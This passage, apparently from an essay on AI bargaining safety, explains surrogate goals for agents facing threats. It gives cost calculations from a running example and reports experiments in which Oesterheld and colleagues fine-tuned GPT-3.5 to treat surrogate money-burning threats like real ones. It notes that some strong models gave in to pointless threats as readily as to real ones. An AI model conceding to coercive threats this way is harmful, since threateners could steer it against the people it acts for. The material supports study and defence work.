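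In the running example, surrogate goals help most when the target has failed to deter responsive threateners. With the worse classifier, harm done by responsive threateners after a refusal made up 560 of the yearly cost of 640. If they all threatened a surrogate goal instead, the cost would fall to 80. With the better classifier there are no responsive threats to redirect, so the cost stays at 56. A surrogate goal would also limit the damage if a target using Yudkowsky's rule overestimated K. In the case where K was really 1, the target's loss would fall from 850 to about 183.

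A surrogate goal works only if threateners believe that the agent really cares about it, and if carrying out the surrogate threat costs them about the same as carrying out the original. Baumann (2019), in *Surrogate goals and private information*, examines what happens when only the threatener knows these costs. If the surrogate threat, burning money, costs the threatener more than the original threat, the threatener may keep to the original. If it costs less, it may attract threateners who would otherwise stay away. For example, if carrying out the surrogate threat costs them 1 instead of 2, the better classifier no longer deters the eight responsive threateners, though the target pays them only about 8 a year.

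Oesterheld and colleagues tried to give language models a surrogate goal, using 101 scenarios that each contained an ordinary threat and a matching surrogate threat to burn money. They wanted the models to give in equally often to both. A prompt explaining the idea worked poorly. Fine-tuning worked much better, and so did a three-step method in which the model detects a surrogate threat, translates it into an ordinary one, and responds to the translation without seeing the original. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 in 2024, so current models may behave differently. In early trials, some models seemed never to give in to threats, while even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones.

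A surrogate goal may not affect a blind committer. One whose rule is to threaten whatever the target cares about most may switch to the surrogate, but one that has committed to a particular harm won't. This matters little if the agent treats both kinds of threat alike, because its response to the original threat hasn't changed. But the target may be tempted to make its agent concede less to original threats, so that threateners prefer the surrogate. Oesterheld and colleagues warn that conceding less can do damage when a threatener ignores the surrogate goal, perhaps out of incompetence. In the running example, if the agent with the better classifier paid blind committers only half as often as before, its yearly cost would rise from 56 to 128.

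A surrogate goal can't redirect a malfunctioning system either, since the harm a fault causes doesn't depend on what the target cares about. It could even lead the agent to make a new mistake by paying to stop a faulty system from burning its own money. Oesterheld and colleagues tested for a similar mistake with 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn but nobody had made a threat. With the three-step method, the models' chance of acting to save the money changed by roughly 1% to 5%, compared with about 9% after fine-tuning.
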